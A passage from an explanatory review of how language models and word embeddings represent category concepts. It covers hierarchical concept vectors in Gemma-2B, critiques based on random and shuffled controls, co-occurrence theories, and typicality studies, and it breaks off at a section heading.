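A fitted concept vector is much more closely related to the member centroid than the embedding of the concept's name is. Park and colleagues use the members' covariance matrix to change the centroid's direction, then project the original centroid onto the new direction. If the members vary equally in all directions, the direction doesn't change, and the fitted vector is the centroid. Otherwise, the centroid equals the fitted vector plus a perpendicular component, so the fitted vector is never longer than the centroid.

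In practice, the fitted vector is probably quite similar to the centroid. A covariance matrix for vectors of 2,048 numbers has about two million distinct entries, and a category may have only 50 words to estimate them from. Park and colleagues therefore use a standard correction (Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage) that pulls the estimated matrix towards equal variation in all directions, which also pulls the fitted vector towards the centroid. They describe the two vectors as similar, but prefer the fitted one because words scatter more widely around the predicted values with the centroid.

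### The test on Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, a model from Google with two billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. For each WordNet concept, they collected the words of all the concepts below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

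To test whether concept vectors exist, they fitted one to 70 percent of a category's words and projected the remaining 30 percent onto it. On a scale where 1 is the predicted value for members, the held-out words of most categories came out near 1 and random words near 0. They then shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that each word received another word's vector, and repeated the procedure. This time the held-out words also came out near 0, so the fitted vector separated new members from random words only when the words had their real vectors.

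They also computed how the model's output changes when they add the vector for a contrast between two parents, such as "plant" and "animal". According to the theory, this should change the odds between plants and animals without affecting the odds between mammals and reptiles. The table gives the change in log odds, averaged over all pairs of words, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Contrast below it | Change for the contrast below |
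|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 (1.17) | mammal to reptile | −0.06 (1.22) |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 (1.11) | crystal to food | 0.38 (1.54) |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | athlete to player | −0.15 (1.14) |

On average, the result matches the theory's prediction. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds between mammals and reptiles hardly change. But individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change by a factor of three. The theory requires no change for any pair, so it holds only approximately.

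The small average changes are also less impressive than they look. In whitened coordinates the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction, so adding a random vector of length 1 would change the log-odds between two random words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The parent contrasts change the contrasts below them about as much as a random vector would. The large changes in the second column are real effects of the vectors, but most directions would have similarly small effects on other contrasts. Park and colleagues also used vectors fitted to all of the words for this table, with none held out.

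To test hierarchical orthogonality, they computed the cosine between each parent and the refinement of its child, and found values close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. They report similar values for verbs, and for nouns in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park and colleagues' procedure on categories of emotions, on nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, and on random, untrained unembedding vectors. All three produced right angles and simplices similar to the published ones. They attribute this to whitening, which makes almost all vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly perpendicular to one another.

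They explain the point with an invented language of six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space. They say whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular to one another. They then call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide bleggs into three kinds: a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". None of these words means anything, but the hierarchy fits the theory perfectly.

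To check this, give the token vectors length 1. The vector for "blegg" must have equal dot products with a, b and c, and a dot product of zero with d, e and f. It must therefore be some multiple t of a + b + c. Its dot product with a is t and its squared length is 3t². The definition requires these to be equal, so t = 1/3 and

blegg = (a + b + c)/3

which is exactly the mean of the members. The vector for "lant" is just a. Then

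blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

as the theorem requires. (Golechha and colleagues print the sum a + b + c instead of the mean. With the sum this product is 1 − 3 = −2, so the scaling is essential, although the right angles between "blegg" and differences such as lant − nant hold either way.)

The same result holds for any number of tokens. If a parent has N words and a child has k of them, both vectors are means of perpendicular tokens, and their dot product is k/(Nk) = 1/N, which is also the parent's squared length. So any nested grouping, however arbitrary, has the predicted right angles. Whitening also subtracts the average token, which changes the cosines between the six vectors from 0 to −0.2. But the dot product of "blegg" with "lant" and the squared length of "blegg" are then both 0.2, so the right angle remains.

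In this example, "blegg" lies exactly at the average of "lant", "nant" and "blip", so the three refinements cancel, but only because "blegg" is the mean of the same tokens. More generally, if a researcher estimates a parent by the mean of all its words, and each of those words belongs to exactly one child, the parent is automatically the average of the children's means, weighted by the number of words in each child. When a parent's fitted vector lies near the average of its children's fitted vectors, this may therefore reflect little more than how the researcher computed them.

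A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. They can be nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between two random vectors of 2,048 numbers is typically only about 0.02 in size. Suppose a made-up category has N words with random vectors, and we use their mean as the concept vector. If we scale the projections so that the predicted value for members is 1, the N words will project to about 1 and all other words to about 0, both with a standard deviation of roughly √(N/2048). For a category of 100 words, the standard deviation is 0.22, small enough to separate the two groups cleanly. With 2,000 words, the groups would overlap heavily.

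The emotion example is weaker. Golechha and colleagues found that joy words project to roughly zero on the vector for "sadness", and object that opposites ought to point in opposite directions. But Park and colleagues' definition asks for zero from every word that doesn't name a kind of sadness, whether it is "delight" or "gravel". Their theorem about parents and children doesn't apply either, because joy isn't a kind of sadness. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of ρ, the cosine between one of them and the difference from it to the other is

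−√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is −0.71 when the two are perpendicular. Two unrelated concepts therefore fail the test for parent and child by a wide margin. This is a gap in the general argument that random vectors are nearly perpendicular. For p to be perpendicular to q − p, p and q must *not* be perpendicular, since their dot product has to equal |p|². The bleggs pass because the parent and the child share tokens, which high dimension alone would not achieve.

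### What the controls establish

Park and colleagues (2025) included controls for this kind of objection. In one, they replaced each child's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from 0, so they concluded that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. That is correct, but the formula above already predicts this result, because a random parent is nearly perpendicular to the child and the cosine should be near −0.71 if their lengths are similar. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, where they say the contrast largely reduces to the random vector not having length zero. The control shows that a child overlaps with its own parent more than with a random concept, but not that the overlap comes from meaning.

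The shuffled vectors are more informative. Shuffling gives every word a meaningless vector but keeps the lists, so the words under "mammal" are still among the words under "animal". With all words included, the right angles remained after shuffling. Park and colleagues accept that set inclusion alone can produce them, and give a proof for random vectors that amounts to the argument about bleggs. The critics are therefore right that the original observation of right angles between parents and refinements across WordNet is not, by itself, evidence of semantic structure.

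Park and colleagues then fitted each concept to a separate random sample of 70 percent of its words, so that the sample for "animal" no longer included all the words used for "mammal". The cosines stayed close to 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones, a value they call "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions.

A short calculation shows that the −0.2 comes from sampling the parent's and child's words separately. Suppose the word vectors are all perpendicular and of equal length, and each concept vector is a plain mean. With complete lists, p · q equals |p|². With separate 70 percent samples, the parent vector is slightly longer because it averages fewer words, and only part of the child's sample also appears in the parent's. On average, p · q is then only 70 percent of |p|². The cosine between the parent and the refinement is about −0.24 for a child with half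 of its parent's words and about −0.16 for a child with a quarter of them. The shuffled vectors therefore behaved roughly as unrelated words should.

Real animal words behave differently because they have something in common. Whatever "dog", "eel" and "sparrow" share appears in both samples, even when the samples contain different words, and it is large enough to outweigh the random differences between the samples. The split-sample test therefore supports Park and colleagues, but mainly on a point the held-out words had already supported, that members of a WordNet category share a direction and new members share it too. The test also shows that no child is much more or less "animal" than the others along that direction. Part of this result is automatic as well. If the parent is the mean of all its words and the children don't overlap, the dot products between the parent and the refinements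 average exactly zero when each child is weighted by its size, so only the departures of individual children from zero are informative.

Comparing siblings gives better evidence, because "bird" and "mammal" share few words, if any. Park and colleagues computed the cosines between all pairs of fitted noun concepts and found that the cosines follow distance in WordNet, with siblings clearly similar. After shuffling, parents and children still resembled each other, as set inclusion predicts, but the similarity between siblings vanished, so that similarity must come from the model's learned vectors. It fits the idea that "bird" and "mammal" both contain a common "animal" component, but it would also fit any other account on which birds and mammals have similar vectors. Nava and Wyart get roughly the same right angles from a model of word co-occurrence alone.

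The evidence for the simplices is the weakest. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, three points almost never lie on a line and four almost never in a plane, so almost any set of alternatives forms a simplex. Golechha and colleagues add that a random vector has almost no chance of falling inside the shape formed by a few others. The theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category gather near one corner, but nonsense categories will also show this pattern when the plot shows the same words used for fitting. The controls with held-out and shuffled words test single concepts, cosines and right angles, and Park and colleagues don't report a matching control for the simplices.

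### Beyond single words and the last layer

The theory depends on the direct link between unembedding vectors and output probabilities, which exists only at the model's last layer. Lee and colleagues stress that its guarantees don't extend to earlier layers. Park and colleagues say that their whitening technique works only for the last layer, and they leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* instead studies those layers by fitting linear maps from a child's representation to its parent's.

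Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tried Park and colleagues' estimator on mathematical concepts, where "is a kind of" has no borderline cases. Every abelian group, for example, is a group. Many of these concepts have names of several tokens, such as "metric space", so Gangloff represented each concept by a model's internal activations at the end of short texts about it, using up to 90 texts per concept. The right angles between parents and refinements did not appear. This doesn't contradict the results for Gemma's unembedding vectors, since both the layer and the kind of data were different. Set inclusion produced the right angles for the bleggs, but it could not do so here, because the texts about a child concept, such as abelian groups, were not a subset of the texts about its parent.

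## The view that the geometry follows from which words occur together

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept vector should do, whereas Nava and Wyart derive it from the text that a model learns from. They argue that if related words appear near each other more often than unrelated ones, word vectors will be arranged hierarchically, including approximate right angles, even if no part of the model is specialised for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart's theory also gives every word its own vector, so unlike Park and colleagues' theory, it makes predictions about the vector for a category's name.

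### From word counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen word in the text is i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is i and j. If words appeared independently of one another, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The ratio R = Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) therefore says how many times more often the two words meet than chance predicts. Nava and Wyart use a rescaled version of this ratio,

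Mᵢⱼ = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

which is 0 for pairs that meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and always lies between −2 and 2.

The link between M and word vectors comes from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. A few hundred numbers per word can't exactly reproduce a table with thousands of rows and columns, and researchers did not know which approximation word2vec learns. Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's training objective with a similar one they could solve. In their version, the dot product of two word vectors approximates Mᵢⱼ as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

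The solution breaks M into components called eigenvectors. Each component assigns every word a positive or negative number, and its eigenvalue measures its strength. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d strongest components, which the model learns one at a time during training, from strongest to weakest.

To check their approximation, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on two billion words of Wikipedia and tested them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Word2vec completed 68.0 percent of the analogies, their simplified version 65.1 percent, and vectors computed directly from M 66.3 percent. M therefore closely approximates what word2vec learns. The simplified version differs from word2vec in two main ways: it uses an approximation of the training objective that is most accurate when the dot products are small, and it weights pairs of words in a particular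 way. It also gives each word a single vector, whereas word2vec trains one for the word itself and another for its role as context.

### Distance in the tree

Nava and Wyart assume that, apart from random fluctuations, R depends only on how many WordNet links separate two words. Their main example is a tree of seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal".

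They measured the relation on Wikipedia, sampling 5,000 pairs of nouns at each distance from zero to six links. The average of M fell roughly exponentially:

M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links. The table shows what this fitted curve implies. The cosines follow because every word in the model has the same squared length, 1.967.

| Links apart | Example | M | Meetings relative to chance | Cosine |
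|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.97 | about 120 times | 1 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 times | 0.29 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 times | 0.085 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 times | 0.025 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.01 | 1.01 times | 0.007 |

The hierarchy therefore has little effect beyond two links. Nava and Wyart checked whether distance is merely a proxy for how specific the two words' closest common ancestor is. When they compared only pairs whose closest common ancestors were at the same depth, M still fell with distance.

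The curve covers only 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and could each be matched to one WordNet concept. The tree built from them allows each concept one parent and omits concepts without a suitable word, so a "parent" in it may be a more distant ancestor in WordNet.

### Why the broad splits come first

Swapping the two branches below "organism", or swapping "bird" with "fish", leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. If M depends only on distance, its components must respect these symmetries. Nava and Wyart prove that each component can be chosen so that it either gives all words at the same level the same number, or contrasts the two branches below a single word and gives zero to every word outside them.

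The strongest component gives every word a number of the same sign, because all the entries of M are positive. Among the contrasts, those between large branches are stronger than those between small ones. The strength of a contrast adds up the similarities within each branch and subtracts the similarities between the two branches. A large branch includes many pairs of fairly similar words, so its contributions accumulate, while "bird" against "fish" involves only two words. With the fitted curve, the seven-word tree has these components:

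| Component | What it separates | Share of the vectors' total squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since all seven words have the same sign | 25% |
| 2 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 20% |
| 3 and 4 | Bird from fish, and flower from tree | 13% each |
| 5 to 7 | Mainly words at different levels | 29% together |

"Organism" is exactly at zero on the second component, midway between the plants and the animals. The third and fourth components are equally strong, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid component. A single component computed from real data may therefore separate both birds from fish and flowers from trees.

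The proof covers larger trees and trees with more than two branches at each word, provided all words at the same level have the same number of branches. WordNet is far less regular. Branches of different sizes break the symmetry, and Nava and Wyart treat irregular trees as disturbed versions of regular ones.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

They tested the prediction on subtrees in which every word has two children, down to three levels below the root, which makes fifteen words. They sampled up to 5,000 such trees for each possible root. For every tree they compared the k strongest components that the theory predicts with the k strongest that they measured, using

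g(k) = (1/k) × ‖UᵀV‖²

where the columns of U and V are the measured and predicted components, and the double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared entries. This equals 1 when the two sets of components span the same subspace, and averages k/15 when one of the subspaces is random. Comparing subspaces avoids penalising harmless mixtures of equally strong components. They then added up the excess of g(k) over k/15 for all k from 1 to 15, a score that would reach 7 for perfect agreement.

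For trees under "organism" and "cognition", the agreement was well above a baseline with shuffled words, both for word2vec and for Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. Results were similar for the other roots. They also held against a stricter baseline, in which Nava and Wyart kept the same fifteen vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. Only 21 roots had trees this deep, but 144 had trees of seven words, and most of those still scored above the stricter baseline.

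The Gemma result is stronger evidence than the word2vec result. Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors from M rather than training the model for this test, and kept 2,048 components to match Gemma's dimension. The word2vec test therefore mostly checks whether tree distance describes M well within small groups of words. Gemma's vectors were not computed from M, so their agreement with the curve was not built in. Still, doing better than shuffled words is a fairly weak test, and other theories that place related words close together would probably pass it too.

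The prediction also applies only to the components of a small set of related words. Karkada and colleagues found that the three strongest components of the full set of Wikipedia embeddings corresponded to biography, government and geography. "Organism against everything else" may not be among the strongest components of a full vocabulary, even if the words under "organism" are arranged as the theory predicts.

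### Near right angles from co-occurrence alone

Nava and Wyart next built artificial embeddings from the fitted curve, without using a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' procedure for fitting concept vectors. The difference between a child's concept vector and its parent's was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, but not when parents were assigned at random. Held-out members also had larger projections than random words, though with more scatter than in Gemma's embeddings.

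The seven-word tree shows why fitted concept vectors matter. If the vector for "animal" is the word's own vector, its cosine with the difference between "bird" and "animal" is −0.60, an angle of about 127 degrees. If it is the mean of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", the cosine is −0.04. Most of this change occurs because the mean includes "bird". The same kind of overlap produced right angles for the bleggs and rubes. Nava and Wyart reduced this overlap by using separate 70 percent samples, as Park and colleagues had done.

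They conclude that right angles of this kind don't show that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. This follows, since a model without such a mechanism also produces them. But the result doesn't establish that Gemma's geometry arose from pairwise co-occurrence, because they did not change the co-occurrences in a training text and check whether the geometry changed. It also doesn't show whether Gemma uses the geometry.

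### What the model implies for averages

Nava and Wyart don't discuss centroids, but their model has definite consequences for them. Take a parent with n children and rescale all vectors to length one. The parent's cosine with each child is x = e^(−1.235), or 0.29. Two children are two links apart, so their cosine with each other is x², or 0.085. By the centroid formulas, the cosine between the parent and the centroid of its children is

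x / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)x²)

| Children averaged | Cosine of the parent with the centroid | Length of the centroid | Distance from the centroid to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

As the number of children grows, their centroid gets closer to the parent in direction, but its length shrinks to 29 percent of the parent's. In this model, the embedding of a category's name therefore points in nearly the same direction as the average of many members but never lies at that average.

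Each child's vector is the sum of 0.29 times the parent's vector and a part of its own, which is at right angles to the parent's vector and to the other children's own parts. Averaging the children's vectors cancels their own parts and leaves 0.29 times the parent's vector. As in the earlier picture, each child has a shared part and a part of its own, but here the shared part points exactly along the vector for the category's name. A child's word vector contains only a shortened copy of its parent's, whereas in Park and colleagues' theory a child's concept vector contains the whole of its parent's.

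The model also predicts that the name will rank high when words are ordered by their closeness to the centroid of its children. Its average cosine with the children is 0.29, against 0.085 for a sibling left out of the centroid. With five or more children, the name is closer to the centroid than any other word, including the children used to compute it. But this applies only to direct children. The centroid of "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" has a cosine of 0.16 with "organism", but 0.30 with both "plant" and "animal". If there are fewer than five branches of equal size, the name of one branch will be closer to the centroid of the lowest-level words than the name of the whole category is.

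The cosine of 1 in the bottom row depends on the exponential curve. As the number of members grows, the cosine between the name and their centroid approaches the average cosine between name and members, divided by the square root of the average cosine between members. Under the exponential curve, this limit is exactly 1 because the cosine between siblings is the square of the cosine between parent and child. Nava and Wyart also tried the curve 1.967 × (1 + d)^(−2.153), and their components again agreed with the data better than shuffled words did. Under this curve, the cosine rises from 0.52 for ten children to 0.67 for fifty, but never exceeds 0.73. Their tests support the coarse-to-fine arrangement under both curves, but don't show whether a name points in the same direction as the centroid of many members.

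### Where real words depart from the model

Measured embeddings fit these predictions poorly. Gupta and colleagues reported averages of 0.16 between individuals and category names and 0.22 between individuals, which would make the limit only 0.34. Their individuals were named people and places, for which the tree model may not hold. But Kommers and colleagues used ordinary categories, and in their word2vec trials the category name was the word nearest to the sum of ten WordNet members only 12.2 percent of the time. If the members are direct children of the category, the tree model predicts that the name will be nearest in almost all such trials.

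Part of the explanation may be that embeddings keep only some of the components. Keeping only the first two components of the seven-word tree raises the cosine between "animal" and "bird" from 0.29 to 0.98, but gives "bird" and "fish" identical vectors. A member left out of an average can then be closer to that average than the category's name is, which is the error that Kommers and colleagues often saw. The cosines in the table of centroids were calculated with all the components, but a real embedding has far fewer dimensions than words.

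Random variation between pairs of words is another likely cause. The curve describes averages over thousands of pairs, and individual pairs depart from it. Nava and Wyart show that moderate noise leaves a group of components roughly in place if their strengths are well separated from those of the others. In the seven-word tree, with self-similarity scaled to 1, the split between plants and animals has a strength of 1.38, well above the next two splits at 0.92. But the fifth component has a strength of 0.88, so even slight noise could mix the finer splits with differences between levels. Noise also matters more when a name has to rank above thousands of other words than when researchers average results over many trees.

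Nava and Wyart removed ambiguous words as far as they could, so their tests don't show what happens to a word like "bass", which belongs in several places in the tree but has only one vector. Even a word with one meaning has properties that the tree doesn't represent. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses a similar theory to explain why embeddings can complete analogies. If attributes such as gender affect which words occur together, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" should resemble the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the idea to continuous attributes, such as the time of year, which can place the months on a circle. Averaging months spaced evenly around the circle cancels their seasonal differences, but averaging only the summer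 months does not. A centroid can therefore retain attributes that have nothing to do with the category.

### Hierarchy learned from properties

An older theory predicts the same coarse-to-fine order without using text. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a simple network that receives an item, such as "canary", and learns to predict its properties, such as "can fly". The network has two layers of weights and computes only weighted sums, so they could calculate exactly how it learns.

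They broke the table of items and properties into components, each linking a contrast between items to a contrast between properties. One component might separate animals from plants and also things that move from things that don't. The time needed to learn a component is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. In hierarchical data the broad distinctions are stronger because they account for more of the table, so the network separates animals from plants first and birds from fish later. Partway through training, its prediction that a salmon can fly may wrongly rise for a while, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but not yet how they differ.

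For a tree of items, the components have the same mathematical form as Nava and Wyart's contrasts between branches. But someone has to supply the list of properties, whereas word2vec needs only text. Also, only the items at the lowest level of the tree, such as "canary" and "salmon", have vectors. "Bird" and "fish" exist only as contrasts between items, so the theory doesn't predict where a category's name should lie.

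Saxe and colleagues describe a category prototype as a weighted average of the properties of all items, with weights that measure how typical each item is. In the prototype for the distinction between birds and fish, typical birds have large positive weights, typical fish have large negative ones, and a rose has a weight near zero. The prototype therefore represents the contrast between birds and fish, not the mean of the birds.

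In Saxe and colleagues' theory, the broadest distinction does not always come first. Mid-level distinctions can become the strongest if items in different mid-level categories have opposing properties, and so negative similarity. They suggest this may be one reason people learn and use names such as "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin".

### Language models and sentence encoders

Gemma learns by predicting the next token from everything before it, so a theory of word2vec doesn't automatically apply to it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, partly connect the two. They study a table of which words ever follow each context in the training text, and argue that the table's leading components shape the unembedding vectors. In a small artificial corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first component separated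 plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. The model again learns stronger components sooner. However, their analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens.

A whole context also contains information that pairs of words do not. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) followed token embeddings during training from small initial values. The embeddings first reflected which outputs tend to go with each token, whatever the rest of the context, and later reflected combinations with more and more context tokens. In an addition task, the embeddings of numbers first lined up in order, and odd numbers separated from even ones later. A theory based on simple statistics could describe the line but miss the split. This may matter less for categories, because Yao and colleagues found that simple statistics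 from real text already group related nouns.

The tree model fits Gemma's unembedding vectors much better than its internal activations. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a Llama model single words such as "Animal" and took the activations from the middle layer. Agreement with the theory was still above the baselines but much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. They did not test words within sentences, where context could show which sense of an ambiguous word is meant.

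Many sentence encoders learn from pairs of texts, such as a question and its answer, by scoring matching pairs above mismatched ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that for two common versions of this training, the ideal score for a pair depends on how much more often it occurs in the training pairs than chance would predict. The geometry would then follow from which texts the developers paired, and two encoders could place "animal" differently if their developers chose different pairs. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023) derives a bound on one such training objective and shows that the bound has the same form as word2vec's objective, with a whole sentence as the context window. It also predicts longer vectors for words whose presence does more to change which other words are likely in the sentence. The tree model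 gives all word vectors the same length, so the two theories would predict different centroids unless researchers first rescaled the vectors.

Some of the hierarchy in CLIP exists before the model has learned anything. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether categories are closest to the concepts below them. They also ran this test on raw pixels, averaged over each category's photographs. About 27 percent of the concepts on other branches violated the expected order, compared with 51 percent after the hierarchy was shuffled. An untrained image encoder gave similar figures. Photographs of related things already resemble one another, so once captions tie words to photographs, CLIP can place "dog" near "labrador" even if the two words never appear in the same caption.

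## The view that one point cannot represent generality

The fourth view is that no single vector can represent a general concept, whether it is the name's embedding, a shared direction or an average, because a point can't capture the range of things a category covers. For example, the numbers from 1 to 9 and the numbers from 4 to 6 both average 5, so someone who knows only the average can't tell the wider set from the narrower one, or see that one contains the other. This objection would hold even if every category's name lay exactly at the average of its members, so it is separate from the empirical complaint that names often lie somewhere else.

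### Names away from the centre

The month names are a good example because their category is so tidy. *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space* treats a vector δ as part of a word's vector v if

δ · v ≥ |δ|²

which means that the projection of v onto δ is at least as long as δ. To find what several words share, the method takes the direction of their sum and gives it the length of the shortest projection among them. From the vectors of November, December, September and May alone, it found a shared part that all twelve month names contain and no other word does, in a vocabulary of 11,000 common words.

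"Months" therefore doesn't contain what the months share. The shared part of all twelve names has a length of 2.08 and "months" has a length of 2.40, so failing the test means that the cosine between them is below 2.08/2.40, or 0.87. The shared part has the same direction as the centroid, so "months" doesn't point exactly at the centroid. The figure of 0.87 is only an upper limit, but "months" isn't far from its members. Its nearest words include "August", "February", "October" and "January" as well as "month", "week" and "year". Other units of time become its main neighbors only after the shared part is removed.

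*Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?* takes the opposite position, that the word2vec vectors of category names "usually (though not necessarily)" serve as centroids. Its evidence is that the words nearest to "vegetable" include tomato, potato, broccoli, onion and cauliflower, and also mango. This shows that members are close to the name, but the name need not be in the middle of them. If members have a cosine of 0.5 with one another and 0.3 with the name, and every other word has a lower cosine with the name, then the name's nearest neighbours are all members. Yet a member left out of the average is closer to that average than the name is. The people and places studied by Gupta and colleagues show a milder version of this pattern.

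A similar pattern appears inside language models. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), another version of the *ExpertLens* paper, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues looked for the neurons that respond to a given concept. For each concept they used 400 generated sentences that contain it and 1,000 about other concepts. A neuron counts as an expert on "dog" if its activity separates the dog sentences from the rest well enough. They measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of experts the concepts share by the number that belong to either. In the largest model they studied, with 12 billion parameters, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of word similarity. For cosines between embeddings from the final layer, the correlation never got above 0.25.

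They then took ten categories with four members each. Of the experts that all four members shared, between 32 percent (for "occupation") and 76 percent (for "sport") were also experts on the category. When they assigned categories to the wrong members, the figure was between 0.6 and 15 percent. The model therefore connects a category with what its members have in common. But when they compared concepts in pairs, a category overlapped less with its members than the members did with one another. For example, "dog" and "cat" overlapped more with each other than either did with "animal".

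An example with invented counts shows how both results can be true. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have 100 experts each and share 60 of them, so their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. If the experts on "animal" were exactly those 60, its overlap with "dog" would be 60/100, which is higher. But "animal" had only 42 percent of the shared experts when this was measured. With 25 of the 60 experts and no others, its overlap with "dog" would be 0.25, and any experts of its own would lower this. So the weak ties suggest that the model's representation of "animal" isn't simply what the animals have in common. Fedzechkina and colleagues propose that two members of a category may be used in more similar ways than a member and the category itself. However, their measure is of shared neurons and doesn't show where the embedding of a name lies.

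### Typical members and the name

If the embedding of a category's name lies at the centre of the category in Rosch's sense, typical members should be closer to it than untypical ones. Researchers test this by ranking members by their cosine similarity to the name and measuring how well that order correlates with people's typicality ratings. Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman did this for English and Dutch in 2019 and concluded that word embeddings account poorly for typicality.

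In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023), Renner, Denis and colleagues returned to the question using BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence. They used ratings that Rosch published in 1975 and 2005 ratings by younger and older British adults. The table gives some of their average correlations.

| How the method ranks members | Younger adults, 2005 | Older adults, 2005 | Rosch, 1975 |
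|---|---|---|---|
| How often the member's word occurs | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Cosine with the name, word2vec | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Cosine with the name, BERT, one average vector per word | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with the name, BERT, several vectors per word | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| WordNet combined with word frequency | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The word2vec cosines matched the British ratings no better than the frequency of each member's word did. No method could be expected to reach a correlation of 1, since people don't fully agree with each other. For the pairs that appear in both sources, Rosch's ratings correlated at 0.66 with those of the younger British adults and at 0.57 with those of the older ones.

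The fourth row gives the fourth view limited support. Renner and colleagues grouped each word's BERT embeddings into clusters and represented the word by the average of each cluster, so "orange" could have separate vectors for the fruit and the colour. They then compared each member with its category using the closest pair of vectors, one from each word. The gain over a single vector was largest for "tools", a word with eight senses in WordNet. One point is evidently not enough for an ambiguous word. But a word can be general without being ambiguous, and "animal" would cover many things even if it had only one sense. The BERT figures are also slightly inflated, because they come from whichever layer did best on these same ratings.

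Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran the test on more than 40 models with 1,049 items in 34 categories. For vectors taken from the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT, roughly 0.25 to 0.40 for word2vec and similar models, and below 0.15 for most models built to generate text, such as Llama and Gemma. Yet the same models grouped the items quite well. When the researchers clustered the input vectors with an algorithm, the agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The layers that grouped the items best had lower correlations with typicality than the input layer.

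Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their internal structure. Their evidence doesn't quite support the claim about internal structure, because their typicality test measured distances from the embedding of the category's name. If "bird" is in an odd place, those distances will be a poor guide to typicality even if the birds themselves are arranged sensibly around a centre. The finding about boundaries avoids this problem because it came from clustering the members' own vectors.

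There is also a simple reason to expect weak correlations. Suppose again that each member's vector is a shared part u plus a part dᵢ of its own, and that v is the name. Then

v · mᵢ = v · u + v · dᵢ

The first term is the same for every member, so for vectors of equal length the ranking depends only on the second term. That term measures how much the name happens to resemble each member's peculiarities. The ranking can reflect typicality only if typical members contain more of the shared part, or if their peculiarities resemble the name's.

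Centroids may predict typicality better than category names do. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), the dot product between an object's vector and the centroid of its category had a median correlation of 0.55 with typicality. But the model learned its vectors from people's behaviour instead of text, which is more direct evidence of how people see the objects. Each object also contributed to its own centroid, which favours objects with long vectors. None of these studies ranks the same members in the same text embeddings by closeness to both the name and the centroid, which would show whether the problem lies in the name or in the arrangement of the members.

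### Lions, manes and shared contexts

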